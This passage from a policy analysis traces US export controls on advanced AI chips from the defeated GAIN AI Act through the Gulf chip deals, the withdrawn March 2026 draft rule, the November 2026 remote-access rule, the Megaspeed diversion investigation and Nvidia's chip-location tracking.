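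The GAIN AI Act's absence from the House defense bill does not fully explain its defeat. A measure to restrict American investment in Chinese technology was also in the Senate's bill but not the House's, and restrictions of that kind did make it into the final law. Unlike that measure, the GAIN AI Act would have interfered directly with Nvidia's sales, and a White House adviser had asked senators to remove it. Because Nvidia and the administration both wanted the act defeated, the comparison can't separate their influence.

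Two cloud companies that are among Nvidia's largest customers supported the bill, but a coalition that included Nvidia and the White House defeated it. The dispute was over sales to China, and the cloud companies may have cared less about it than they would about a limit on their own data centers abroad.

In March 2026, Banks was still urging Congress to pass S. 3150, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). The idea of priority for American buyers also reappeared in the AI OVERWATCH Act, a separate bill which would require that sales to adversaries not reduce the supply for American customers, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

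### What survived in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales

Within weeks of the bill's defeat, BIS adopted a weaker form of the same idea while loosening controls on China. Its January 2026 rule opened the way to sales there of the H200, whose TPP is more than three times the level at which the GAIN AI Act's sponsors had wanted BIS to refuse licenses. The rule kept the bill's requirement that sellers certify that a sale will not delay American orders, and it capped shipments to China at half of those for use in the United States.

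The certification resembles the bill's backlog clause, but it gives American buyers no right of first refusal. They get no notice of a proposed sale and cannot claim the chips. A startup that has waited months for H200s may never learn that Nvidia has applied to send some to Shanghai, so BIS has to judge the seller's promise without hearing from the customers the condition is supposed to protect. BIS can also change the condition by issuing another rule, whereas a statute would have bound the agency.

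The ceiling limits sales to China to half of US shipments, whether or not American orders are unfilled. In the earlier example, if Nvidia filled both foreign orders, it would ship 75,000 chips to American customers and could send up to 37,500 to China. The Chinese order for 10,000 would be within the limit even though American orders for 20,000 chips went unfilled. Only the certification about delays could block the sale, and Nvidia might argue that an order due next quarter is not late. The ceiling could matter more as the H200 ages, because American customers who switch to newer chips will buy fewer H200s, which will lower the limit on sales to China.

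The January rule did not give American buyers priority over partner countries or exempt trusted American companies. The hyperscalers got a similar exemption only in July 2026, when BIS let named American companies bring AI chips into the UAE without a license.

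## Large sales on conditions, from the Gulf deals to the withdrawn worldwide license rule

Before BIS exempted those American companies in July 2026, the US government had spent more than a year negotiating large chip sales to the Gulf on conditions. BIS approves a conditional sale if the buyer, or the buyer's government, does something in return, whereas under a cap it refuses every sale above a certain number, however trustworthy the buyer.

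Some conditions protect security, such as requiring a buyer to admit inspectors, meet cybersecurity standards or turn away certain customers. Others are commercial, such as a promise to invest in the United States, which brings in money but does not keep chips out of China. The Diffusion Rule combined quantity caps with security conditions. The Gulf agreements that followed allowed much larger quantities and added commercial conditions.

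### What the Gulf governments agreed to

On May 15, 2025, two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would eventually have 5 gigawatts of capacity, making it the largest such project outside the United States, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 (2025) later described its main project there, Stargate UAE, as a 1-gigawatt cluster it was building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

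The UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, perhaps until 2030, according to sources in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025). Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* explains that G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies with data centers in the country would get the rest. The White House and the Commerce Department left these numbers out of their announcements.

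A quota of 500,000 chips a year is also a limit, but a very high one. Judging from Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's Ascend 950, Nvidia's GB300 has a TPP of roughly 55,000, so 500,000 of them would total 27.5 billion. The UAE could have imported that much every year, which is about 35 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let BIS license for the whole country through 2027.

In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to a White House statement in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* puts the Emirati investment commitment at $1.4 trillion over ten years, with each side expected to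 match the other dollar for dollar.

Saudi Arabia committed to invest $600 billion. This included more than $40 billion in data center and chip deals involving AMD, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE, US on verge of 500,000 AI chip annual quota deal*. The main Saudi buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

### Who got licenses, and on what terms

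These agreements did not replace the license requirement, and BIS approved the first shipments slowly. Microsoft got its licenses in September 2025 and says it was the first company to do so under the new administration. It already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under earlier licenses. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's computing power.

G42 was not among the recipients of the first permits for Nvidia chips, which the press reported in October, according to The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025). A Microsoft executive predicted that other large American technology companies would receive permits next, and possibly G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). On November 19, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain.

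| Approval | Buyer | Quantity | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier licenses | Microsoft, in the UAE | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | 60,400 A100 equivalents, shipped as GB300s | 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 122,000 |
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 122,000 |

G42's approval was about six times the size of Microsoft's September licenses, although American companies were supposed to receive four-fifths of the chips. Other American companies may have received licenses they did not announce, so the difference doesn't prove that Washington abandoned the split.

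The public knows little about the security conditions. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department said only that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reported that people familiar with the approvals declined to give specifics. Microsoft wrote that it had done substantial work to meet cybersecurity and national security conditions. BIS stations an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, but without the text of the conditions, outsiders can't tell whether a buyer has broken one.

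When Microsoft criticized the Diffusion Rule, it asked the administration to keep strict security standards but drop the caps, and it got roughly that in the UAE. Nvidia got what it wanted most, large new customers besides the American cloud companies. Both companies still had to go through the license process, and Microsoft and OpenAI had to wait months for chips for their Emirati sites, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

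The administration also started the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to promote sales abroad. Companies propose projects, and the government gives the winners priority status and access to loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance. Proposals must comply with export law, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. As designed, the program could make a sale easier to finance, but it did not let companies sell chips that BIS would otherwise have refused to license.

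### The draft rule of March 2026

In early 2026 BIS tried to extend the Gulf approach worldwide. A draft rule would have required a license for virtually all AI chip exports, including those to close allies. After Bloomberg and Reuters reported on the draft, the Commerce Department confirmed on March 5 that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach behind the "historic Middle East agreements".

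The requirements grew with the size of the purchase. Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw a document describing these requirements. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) compares their account with Bloomberg's.

| Size of the installation | What the draft reportedly required |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | A license with a fairly simple review, or an exemption if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster |
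| Up to 100,000 | Preclearance for larger clusters, and assurances from the buyer's government to Washington |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| More than 200,000 owned by one company in one country | Direct involvement of the host government, with security commitments and "matching" investment in American AI infrastructure |

The two news agencies disagreed about the conditions for the top level. Alper and Nellis reported that a government could offer either investment or security guarantees, while Bloomberg reported that it would have to offer both and that only allies would qualify. The difference matters because a trusted ally could presumably have given security guarantees without paying anything.

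The draft would have allowed far larger sales than the Diffusion Rule's caps. Its top threshold of 200,000 GB300s is about 11 billion TPP for one company, some 14 times the Diffusion Rule's cap on licensed chips for a whole country. But the Diffusion Rule had exempted 18 close partners from its caps, and the draft gave them no exemption. The UAE could therefore have bought more chips under the draft, while Germany would have faced conditions that the Biden administration had not imposed on it.

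### A British data center with 220,000 chips

Nscale, a British neocloud, was planning to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips at four sites in the United States and Europe. Because the sites are in several countries, Nscale would probably have stayed below the top threshold in each. Suppose it instead installed 220,000 GB300s in Britain and owned them all.

Under the rules in force in March 2026, Nvidia could ship these chips without a license because Britain is in country group A:5. Under the draft, Nscale could have started with a test installation of 1,000 chips after a simple review. To expand to 80,000, it would have needed preclearance and assurances from the British government. At 150,000, American officials might have asked to inspect the site. For the full 220,000, the British government would have had to take part in the approval and, if Bloomberg's account is right, arrange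 matching investment in the United States.

At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $8.8 billion. The draft set no ratio for the matching investment, so the required amount might have been $8.8 billion, half that, or more if Washington also counted buildings and power equipment. It is also unclear who would have paid. The UAE can direct its state investment funds to build in Texas, but the British government would have had to spend public money or persuade private companies to invest. A rich Gulf state can therefore meet such a condition more easily than most allies can.

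Nscale might have avoided the condition by owning 110,000 chips and letting Microsoft own the other 110,000 in the same building. Neither company would have owned more than 200,000, but the data center would have been just as powerful. A threshold based on ownership makes some sense for commercial bargaining, but it is a poor way to limit the computing power at a site.

Microsoft's position would also have depended on details the press did not report. Alper and Nellis described the government assurances as a requirement for foreign firms, so the draft may have set looser rules for an American hyperscaler's own chips.

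### The objections to a worldwide license

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration national security official, told Reuters that the draft could help stop diversion of chips to China and make the largest AI data centers more secure. But he considered a global license requirement too broad, and worried that the administration meant to use it as leverage in negotiations with allies.

The investment condition supports his suspicion. Inspecting a British data center might reveal missing chips, but British investment in an Ohio data center would not make the British one safer. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) also described Trump as viewing chip exports as a bargaining tool.

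A supporter could reply that a rule with no exempt countries is harder to evade, because smugglers choose countries where chip sales don't need a license. That is a good reason to make every large buyer report where its chips are, but it doesn't explain why the buyer's government should invest in America.

An industry source told Axios that the draft was essentially "diffusion 2.0". The comparison is fair for the worldwide license requirement, but the reported draft had no country caps. Companies could have bought very large numbers of chips if they and their governments met the conditions, though BIS could still have refused them case by case. Capacity's *Washington AI Nvidia chip rules could threaten digital sovereignty* argued that buyers abroad would not know when they could build, or whether Washington would treat them and their competitors equally. Nvidia and AMD did not immediately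 respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

### What is known about the withdrawal

BIS sent the draft to the White House budget office on February 26 for review by other agencies, then withdrew it on March 13. The official record includes no reason for the withdrawal, as BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* explains. Because BIS had never published the rule, the withdrawal changed nobody's legal obligations, and Britain could keep importing chips without a license.

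The White House had made its opposition clear eight days earlier. A senior official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls. Another administration official called it a "very, very early set of ideas". That description is hard to reconcile with Axios' report that the draft was 129 pages long, was BIS's sixth version, and had left the Commerce Department through a process that requires the secretary's signature.

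After the withdrawal, a US official said the rule had always been a draft. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that a former official thought the decision probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI dominance with national security. The timing fits that guess, since the budget office had until March 12 to return the other agencies' comments and BIS withdrew the rule the next day.

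Lobbying may also have contributed to the withdrawal. People familiar with the draft rule told Freifeld that it seemed quite burdensome, and the industry source and the White House official both objected to its resemblance to Biden's policy. But neither Freifeld nor Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, reported that any company had asked for the withdrawal. White House opposition is documented and would have been enough to stop the rule without any lobbying by Nvidia.

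### From conditional licenses to an exemption

Four months later, BIS gave up much of its control over the UAE's purchases as well. The July 2026 exemption let G42, Core42, Emirati government agencies and the eight American companies import any number of chips. BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

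Under the rule's one new condition, G42 and Core42 will have to apply again to keep their access if they have not become American companies by April 6, 2027. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). American ownership would give Washington more oversight of the company, but it isn't a substitute for rules on who may use the chips.

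Leber and colleagues argue that the exemption removed the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. The licenses had limited Chinese customers' remote access, and those limits ended when companies no longer needed a license. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access may have closed part of that gap. But the administration had given up the old limits in July without any visible new Emirati concession on China or Russia. BIS instead cited the UAE's existing export controls and its help during the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began in February.

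The war has also disrupted the buildout. In March, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target. The Emirati government now plans to spread the campus over smaller sites around the country, some possibly underground (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, citing Reuters). The effect on the cost and schedule is unknown. Inspectors would presumably find it harder to count chips at a dozen hardened sites than on one campus.

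Evidence about deliveries is patchy. In January 2026, G42's managers expected their first advanced chips within months, according to ServerNews. In late October, the company still expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to start operating before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The UAE Embassy gives a higher figure of 500 megawatts for the campus in 2026.

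If a GB300 needs about 3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 200 megawatts would power roughly 67,000 chips. That is nearly twice the number BIS approved for G42 in November 2025. Without the July exemption, G42 would therefore have needed more licenses, or chips licensed to its American partners, to fill even the first stage.

Saudi Arabia still needs licenses, but Humain expanded its Nvidia deal in October by 84 megawatts, enough for about 28,000 GB300s on the same assumption. It set aside 50 of those megawatts for an undisclosed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

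### Whether Washington can enforce conditions on a deal it profits from

Commercial and security conditions create opposite incentives for enforcement. Washington loses money if the UAE invests less than it promised, so it has reason to object. But if G42 rents chips to a forbidden Chinese customer, punishing it could endanger those same investments, so an administration that wants the money may prefer not to investigate closely.

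A seller faces a similar conflict. The March draft would have exempted small installations if exporters such as Nvidia monitored them, but a company that reports a customer may lose that customer's next order. The company would still have some reason to report honestly, because concealing a violation could lead to penalties and the loss of export privileges. Even so, a regulator would want to check the reports itself, at least for the seller's largest buyers.

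Some people close to the president also have financial ties to the UAE. MGX used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Warren called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about the July rule. These ties don't show why BIS relaxed the controls, and Emirati help in the war is a plausible explanation. But the ties give G42 a reason to doubt that Washington would carry out a threat against it.

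The main argument that Washington can enforce its conditions is that buyers will need more chips. Data centers grow in stages and their hardware ages quickly, so a company that breaks the terms of one shipment risks losing the next. Lawfare argues that only the United States can supply advanced chips at the scale the Gulf wants, and Huawei's limited output supports this. Refusing G42 another 35,000 chips would have cost Nvidia about $1.4 billion in sales, which it could probably have made up elsewhere during the shortage. G42 would have lost about half of the first stage of its main project.

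Washington has used this power before. In 2024, G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which helped clear the way for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. In October 2025, American companies got chips in the UAE while G42 had to wait. Both examples show that the UAE will make concessions to get chips, but the first concession was limited because control of the Chinese holdings passed to another investment vehicle under the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42.

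This power is strongest when each shipment needs approval. After July 2026, BIS could still remove a company from the exempt list by amending the regulation, and its rules against forbidden users and uses still applied. But it would have to act to stop the shipments, whereas before it could have withheld a license. Removing G42 would also be a public break with a government that had just helped the United States in a war. The April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42 makes stopping shipments to them easier, because BIS can let their approvals lapse.

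## Limits on partner countries to stop diversion to China

Four months after waiving the license requirement for favored buyers in the UAE, BIS imposed one on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to stop diversion to China. The companies could not attack this limit as they had attacked the Diffusion Rule's caps, because few people will defend smuggling. They could still argue about who should have to prove that a sale is safe.

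### How chips and computing power reach China

Diversion usually begins with a legal sale. A company in a third country orders servers, the seller checks the buyer and ships the servers, and the buyer or a later owner sends them on to China without a license. Chipmakers often sell to server manufacturers, who sell to data centers or resellers, so a chipmaker such as Nvidia may never have dealt with the company that breaks the law.

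With remote access, the other form of diversion, the chips stay where they are, and the data center's owner can cut off the Chinese customer.

Investigators need different evidence to detect smuggled chips than to detect Chinese companies using chips remotely. An inspector can visit a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and count the chips. If some are missing, the owner has to explain where they went. To find out who is using the chips that are there, the inspector needs customer contracts and records of use, and the customer named in the contract may be a local company acting for a Chinese one.

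Shipping the chips to China without a license was a violation, while renting them out in Malaysia was generally legal until November 2026. An accusation that a company "gave China access to chips" could therefore refer to either a crime or ordinary business.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known suspected case of diversion to China involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. On November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on their investigation that they did not typically comment on open cases but wanted to correct inaccurate reports.

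According to the statement, Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

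The statement does not give the results of the visit, and it refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". It mentions charges against 17 defendants in semiconductor smuggling cases, but none against Megaspeed.

A week later, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the listing rule, under which the companies now need a license for everything the export regulations cover, with a presumption of denial. BIS's stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are, or will become, involved in diversion. As Bot Mutiny points out, BIS does not say in the rule that any diversion took place.

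| Claim about Megaspeed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commerce has been investigating since 2024 | Confirmed by the government |
| Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025 | Confirmed by the government |
| The company poses a significant risk of diversion | Official judgment, made for the Entity List |
| Nvidia chips went from the company to China | Suspicion; Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing |
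| The company committed a crime | Under investigation; the joint statement mentions no charge |

ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has said it complies with all applicable American and local laws.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. At $40,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips if none of it were spent on servers and networking. This is an estimate of how many chips Megaspeed reportedly bought, not how many, if any, it diverted.

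If proved, the case would be strong evidence for limits on partner countries, because one intermediary in a friendly country would have bought more AI chips than the Diffusion Rule would have let BIS license for most countries through 2027. Even without proof, the case shows how slowly the system works, since seventeen months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and the Entity List rule. A "no sell" list binds only the company that keeps it, so during those months other sellers had to rely on their own checks.

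### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's interim final rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. It contains two main controls, one based on where chips go and the other on who uses them.

The first is the license requirement for the five countries. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

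The second control applies to data centers anywhere, including in allies such as Germany and Japan. A seller needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP (about 218 GB300s) to a company from China, Macau or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews these applications case by case.

The duty also continues after the sale. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, its owner or operator needs a license. This applies even if that owner had no part in the original export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions.

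BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent 10,000 chips in Malaysia to recommend videos without the data center needing a license, but the data center would need one if the company used the chips to train a chatbot. The same chips can do both jobs, so the data center's operator would have to know what its customer is running to tell the difference, and cloud companies usually promise their customers not to look.

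The threshold also leaves a gap for chips spread across separate data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers count together only if their networks let them share resources and balance work as a single system. A Chinese developer could rent 200 GB300s from each of ten unrelated operators and stay under the threshold at every one. It would have trouble training one large model on those 2,000 chips, because training requires fast connections between them. But it could use them to run finished models for customers, since each site could answer requests separately. BIS wrote the rule to cover both uses, but it restricts training more effectively than running models.

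The rule also affects chip designers in the five countries. When a foundry makes an advanced chip, BIS presumes it is a restricted data center chip unless someone shows otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers from countries that need a license for AI chips. A designer in Singapore may now find it harder to get an advanced chip made in Taiwan, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI data centers.

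BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could also put companies on the Entity List.

### What remains of the Diffusion Rule

The same document formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after BIS promised to. Until then, the worldwide license requirement remained in the regulations although nobody enforced it, and companies could not be sure which of the rule's other provisions still applied.

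BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, several related license exceptions, and the control on exporting model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept an exception for companies that make advanced chips and related equipment. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

The November rule sets no cap on any country. A Malaysian company could in principle import more than the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country under ordinary licenses, if BIS approved each shipment. But the Diffusion Rule gave buyers a published number to plan around, and it is unclear how many licenses BIS will now grant in Malaysia.

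### The same order from two buyers

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud and an American hyperscaler each want to install 10,000 GB300s in Johor. Each order comes to about 550 million TPP and costs about $400 million at $40,000 a chip.

| | Malaysian neocloud | American hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| License to bring the chips into Malaysia | Required | Not required |
| Regular reports on shipments | Whatever the license demands | Monthly |
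| Renting 2,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer | License required | License required |
| Renting 200 of them to the same developer | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Renting 2,000 for a Chinese retailer's recommendations | Exempt from the data center control | Exempt from the data center control |

The hyperscaler's supplier can ship as soon as the chips are ready, but the neocloud's supplier has to apply to BIS for a license. The neocloud may have to pay for land, power and an empty building while it waits. A bank lending it the $400 million would want to know what happens if the license never comes. Local customers who can't wait will probably rent from the hyperscaler.

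The advantage disappears once a large Chinese AI developer wants to rent chips. The exemption removes the need for a license based on the destination, but not the need for one for data centers that serve Chinese companies, so both cloud companies would have to turn the developer away or apply for that license.

Malaysian companies that only rent out buildings should do better than those that buy chips. If a hyperscaler leases the space and owns the chips inside, the chips are going to an American company. A neocloud could also avoid the requirement by finding an American parent, since the exemption depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

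American ownership has some bearing on the risk of smuggling, because US prosecutors can reach a company in Seattle more easily than one in Kuala Lumpur, and the Seattle company has more to lose. But the exemption covers every American company and no foreign ones, regardless of their controls or compliance records. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, let foreign companies earn better terms by passing an audit. BIS could have offered something similar in November, which would have limited diversion just as much while giving American companies less of an advantage.

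### Who wrote the rule, and when

BIS's press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no reason for the arrangement. The arrangement may mean that the White House no longer trusted Commerce to be strict, or only that it wanted the rule quickly. Either way, relationships that a company had spent years building with BIS officials would have been less useful. Johnson notes that Commerce issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. Companies already have to obey it but can comment until January 19, 2027.

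The timing was bad for Nvidia. According to ChinaTechNews, Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, in a scandal centered on Megaspeed. The board reinstated him on November 23, the day BIS filed the Megaspeed listing, as *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported. Morrison Foerster wrote that the rule came amid predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration was handling diversion.

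The scandal probably affected the date of the rule more than its content. The rule runs to 132 pages, too many to draft in a week, and the law firm Wiley called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. But a company under that much suspicion was poorly placed to ask for changes or delay, and the administration had good reason to show Congress that it was acting. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule on the day it appeared. He said it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years, and did not mention the burden on partner countries (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

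### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Investors were the first to react to the US AI chip rule. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data center business, fell by as much as 19% on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

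The Malaysian government told operators to comply but had trouble finding out what the rules required. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data center services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that companies also needed help with the new licenses.

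After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia ordered the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to host the seven companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them. The order went further in some respects than American law required, since the Entity List restricts the supply of goods to listed companies but does not forbid all business with them.

On December 1, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the controls without knowing which companies were importing the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of those companies.

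The complaint is fair, because BIS threatens to punish countries that tolerate evasion while sellers and American officials hold much of the information a country would need to prevent it. The new rule will give BIS more of that information, from license applications that name the foreign buyers and monthly reports on the American ones. But BIS may not be able to share it, because US law generally keeps license details confidential. Malaysia could collect the names itself by requiring importers to register, but this would do little about chips that arrived before November.

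The Straits Times quotes Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim as saying the same day that American companies making chips in Malaysia could export them only to the United States. His remarks were about that condition and did not amount to acceptance of the new rule. He had concerns about the restrictions on chips for data centers and had raised Malaysia's position with President Trump in Manila. But Malaysia has good reason to cooperate against smuggling whatever it thinks of the license requirement, because it needs American investment, including a $15 billion project by Google, and its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit.

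Singapore's trade ministry was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong objected more sharply to an American claim that Singapore had excess capacity, calling it "misguided and wrong", according to a Straits Times headline. Singapore can also point out that its officers had visited Megaspeed with BIS agents 17 months earlier. If a country helps with an investigation and is then listed as a risky destination, it may be slower to help with the next one.

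The Megaspeed listing covers companies in three of the five countries, but none in Brazil or Indonesia. The public evidence of risk in those two is therefore weaker, although BIS may have unpublished evidence.

### Nvidia's change of position and chip tracking

In 2025, Nvidia played down diversion and resisted controls on its hardware. In May, Huang told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Commerce asked the company for its Megaspeed records the same month. In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that building remote controls into chips would give hackers a way to attack them.

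In December 2025 Nvidia described software that data center operators could choose to install to monitor their chips, including their approximate location. By the end of November 2026, the company had gone from opposing limits and tracking to supporting them, and on November 30 it required foreign neoclouds to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence.

This is partly consistent with what Reber wrote. Reber objected to mechanisms inside the chip that could shut it down, whereas Fleet Intelligence reports on chips. But Nvidia is making a real change by requiring customers to accept a kind of monitoring that it had treated as optional.

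Nvidia had several reasons to change. If the US government believes that foreign neoclouds divert chips to China, it may stop Nvidia from selling to them, and they are part of the fastest-growing share of its business. Monitoring costs Nvidia less than losing those sales would. Nvidia also has more control over a system it runs itself than over one Congress designs. The requirement applies to foreign neoclouds, so it doesn't affect the American hyperscalers, Nvidia's largest customers.

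In 2025, Nvidia described a method for locating a chip by timing its reply to a message from an Nvidia server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 kilometers, so the chip must be within 500 kilometers of the server.

Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur, so a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. If the chip itself signs the reply, a smuggler can't use another computer in Malaysia to reply for it. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network or an indirect route also causes delay.

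This method is accurate enough to show that a chip has probably left for China, but not to find the building it is in. Johor is only a few tenths of a millisecond from Singapore, and ordinary network variation can hide a difference that small. Nvidia compared the expected accuracy with that of other internet-based location services. The method also can't locate a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or has no internet connection. Someone would then have to ask the operator to explain why the chip isn't responding.

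Location tracking helps only against smuggling. If a Malaysian data center rents its chips to a Chinese developer, the software will find every chip where it should be. Detecting such rentals requires checks on customers, and neoclouds have little reason to identify their best customers voluntarily.

### Three bills for the defense act

A year after the GAIN AI Act failed, supporters of stricter controls again tried to use the annual defense bill. They proposed attaching the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act to the NDAA for fiscal 2027.

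The Chip Security Act would affect partner countries most directly. As introduced in May 2025, it has three main parts:

- Within 180 days, the commerce secretary would have to require a way of verifying the location of advanced AI chips before anyone exports them, whatever the destination.
- A company with a license or an exemption would have to tell BIS promptly if it learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering.
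- Commerce would study stronger security mechanisms and could then require them.

The first clause makes no exception for allies, so a chip going to Munich would need the same verification as one going to Kuala Lumpur. It also covers American companies' data centers abroad, unlike the license requirement in the November rule. If software is enough for this verification, the burden on an honest buyer would be small. If Commerce later demanded changes to the hardware, Nvidia would have to redesign its products, and foreign governments would have to trust that nobody could misuse the new features.

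Reber objected to this kind of proposal in 2025. Those objections are much stronger against a mechanism that can disable a chip than against one that reports its location, and the bill's first clause requires only location reporting. Now that Nvidia requires tracking for foreign neoclouds, it can hardly argue that tracking is impossible. It can still dispute who runs the system, whether the hyperscalers must take part, and what happens when a chip stops responding.

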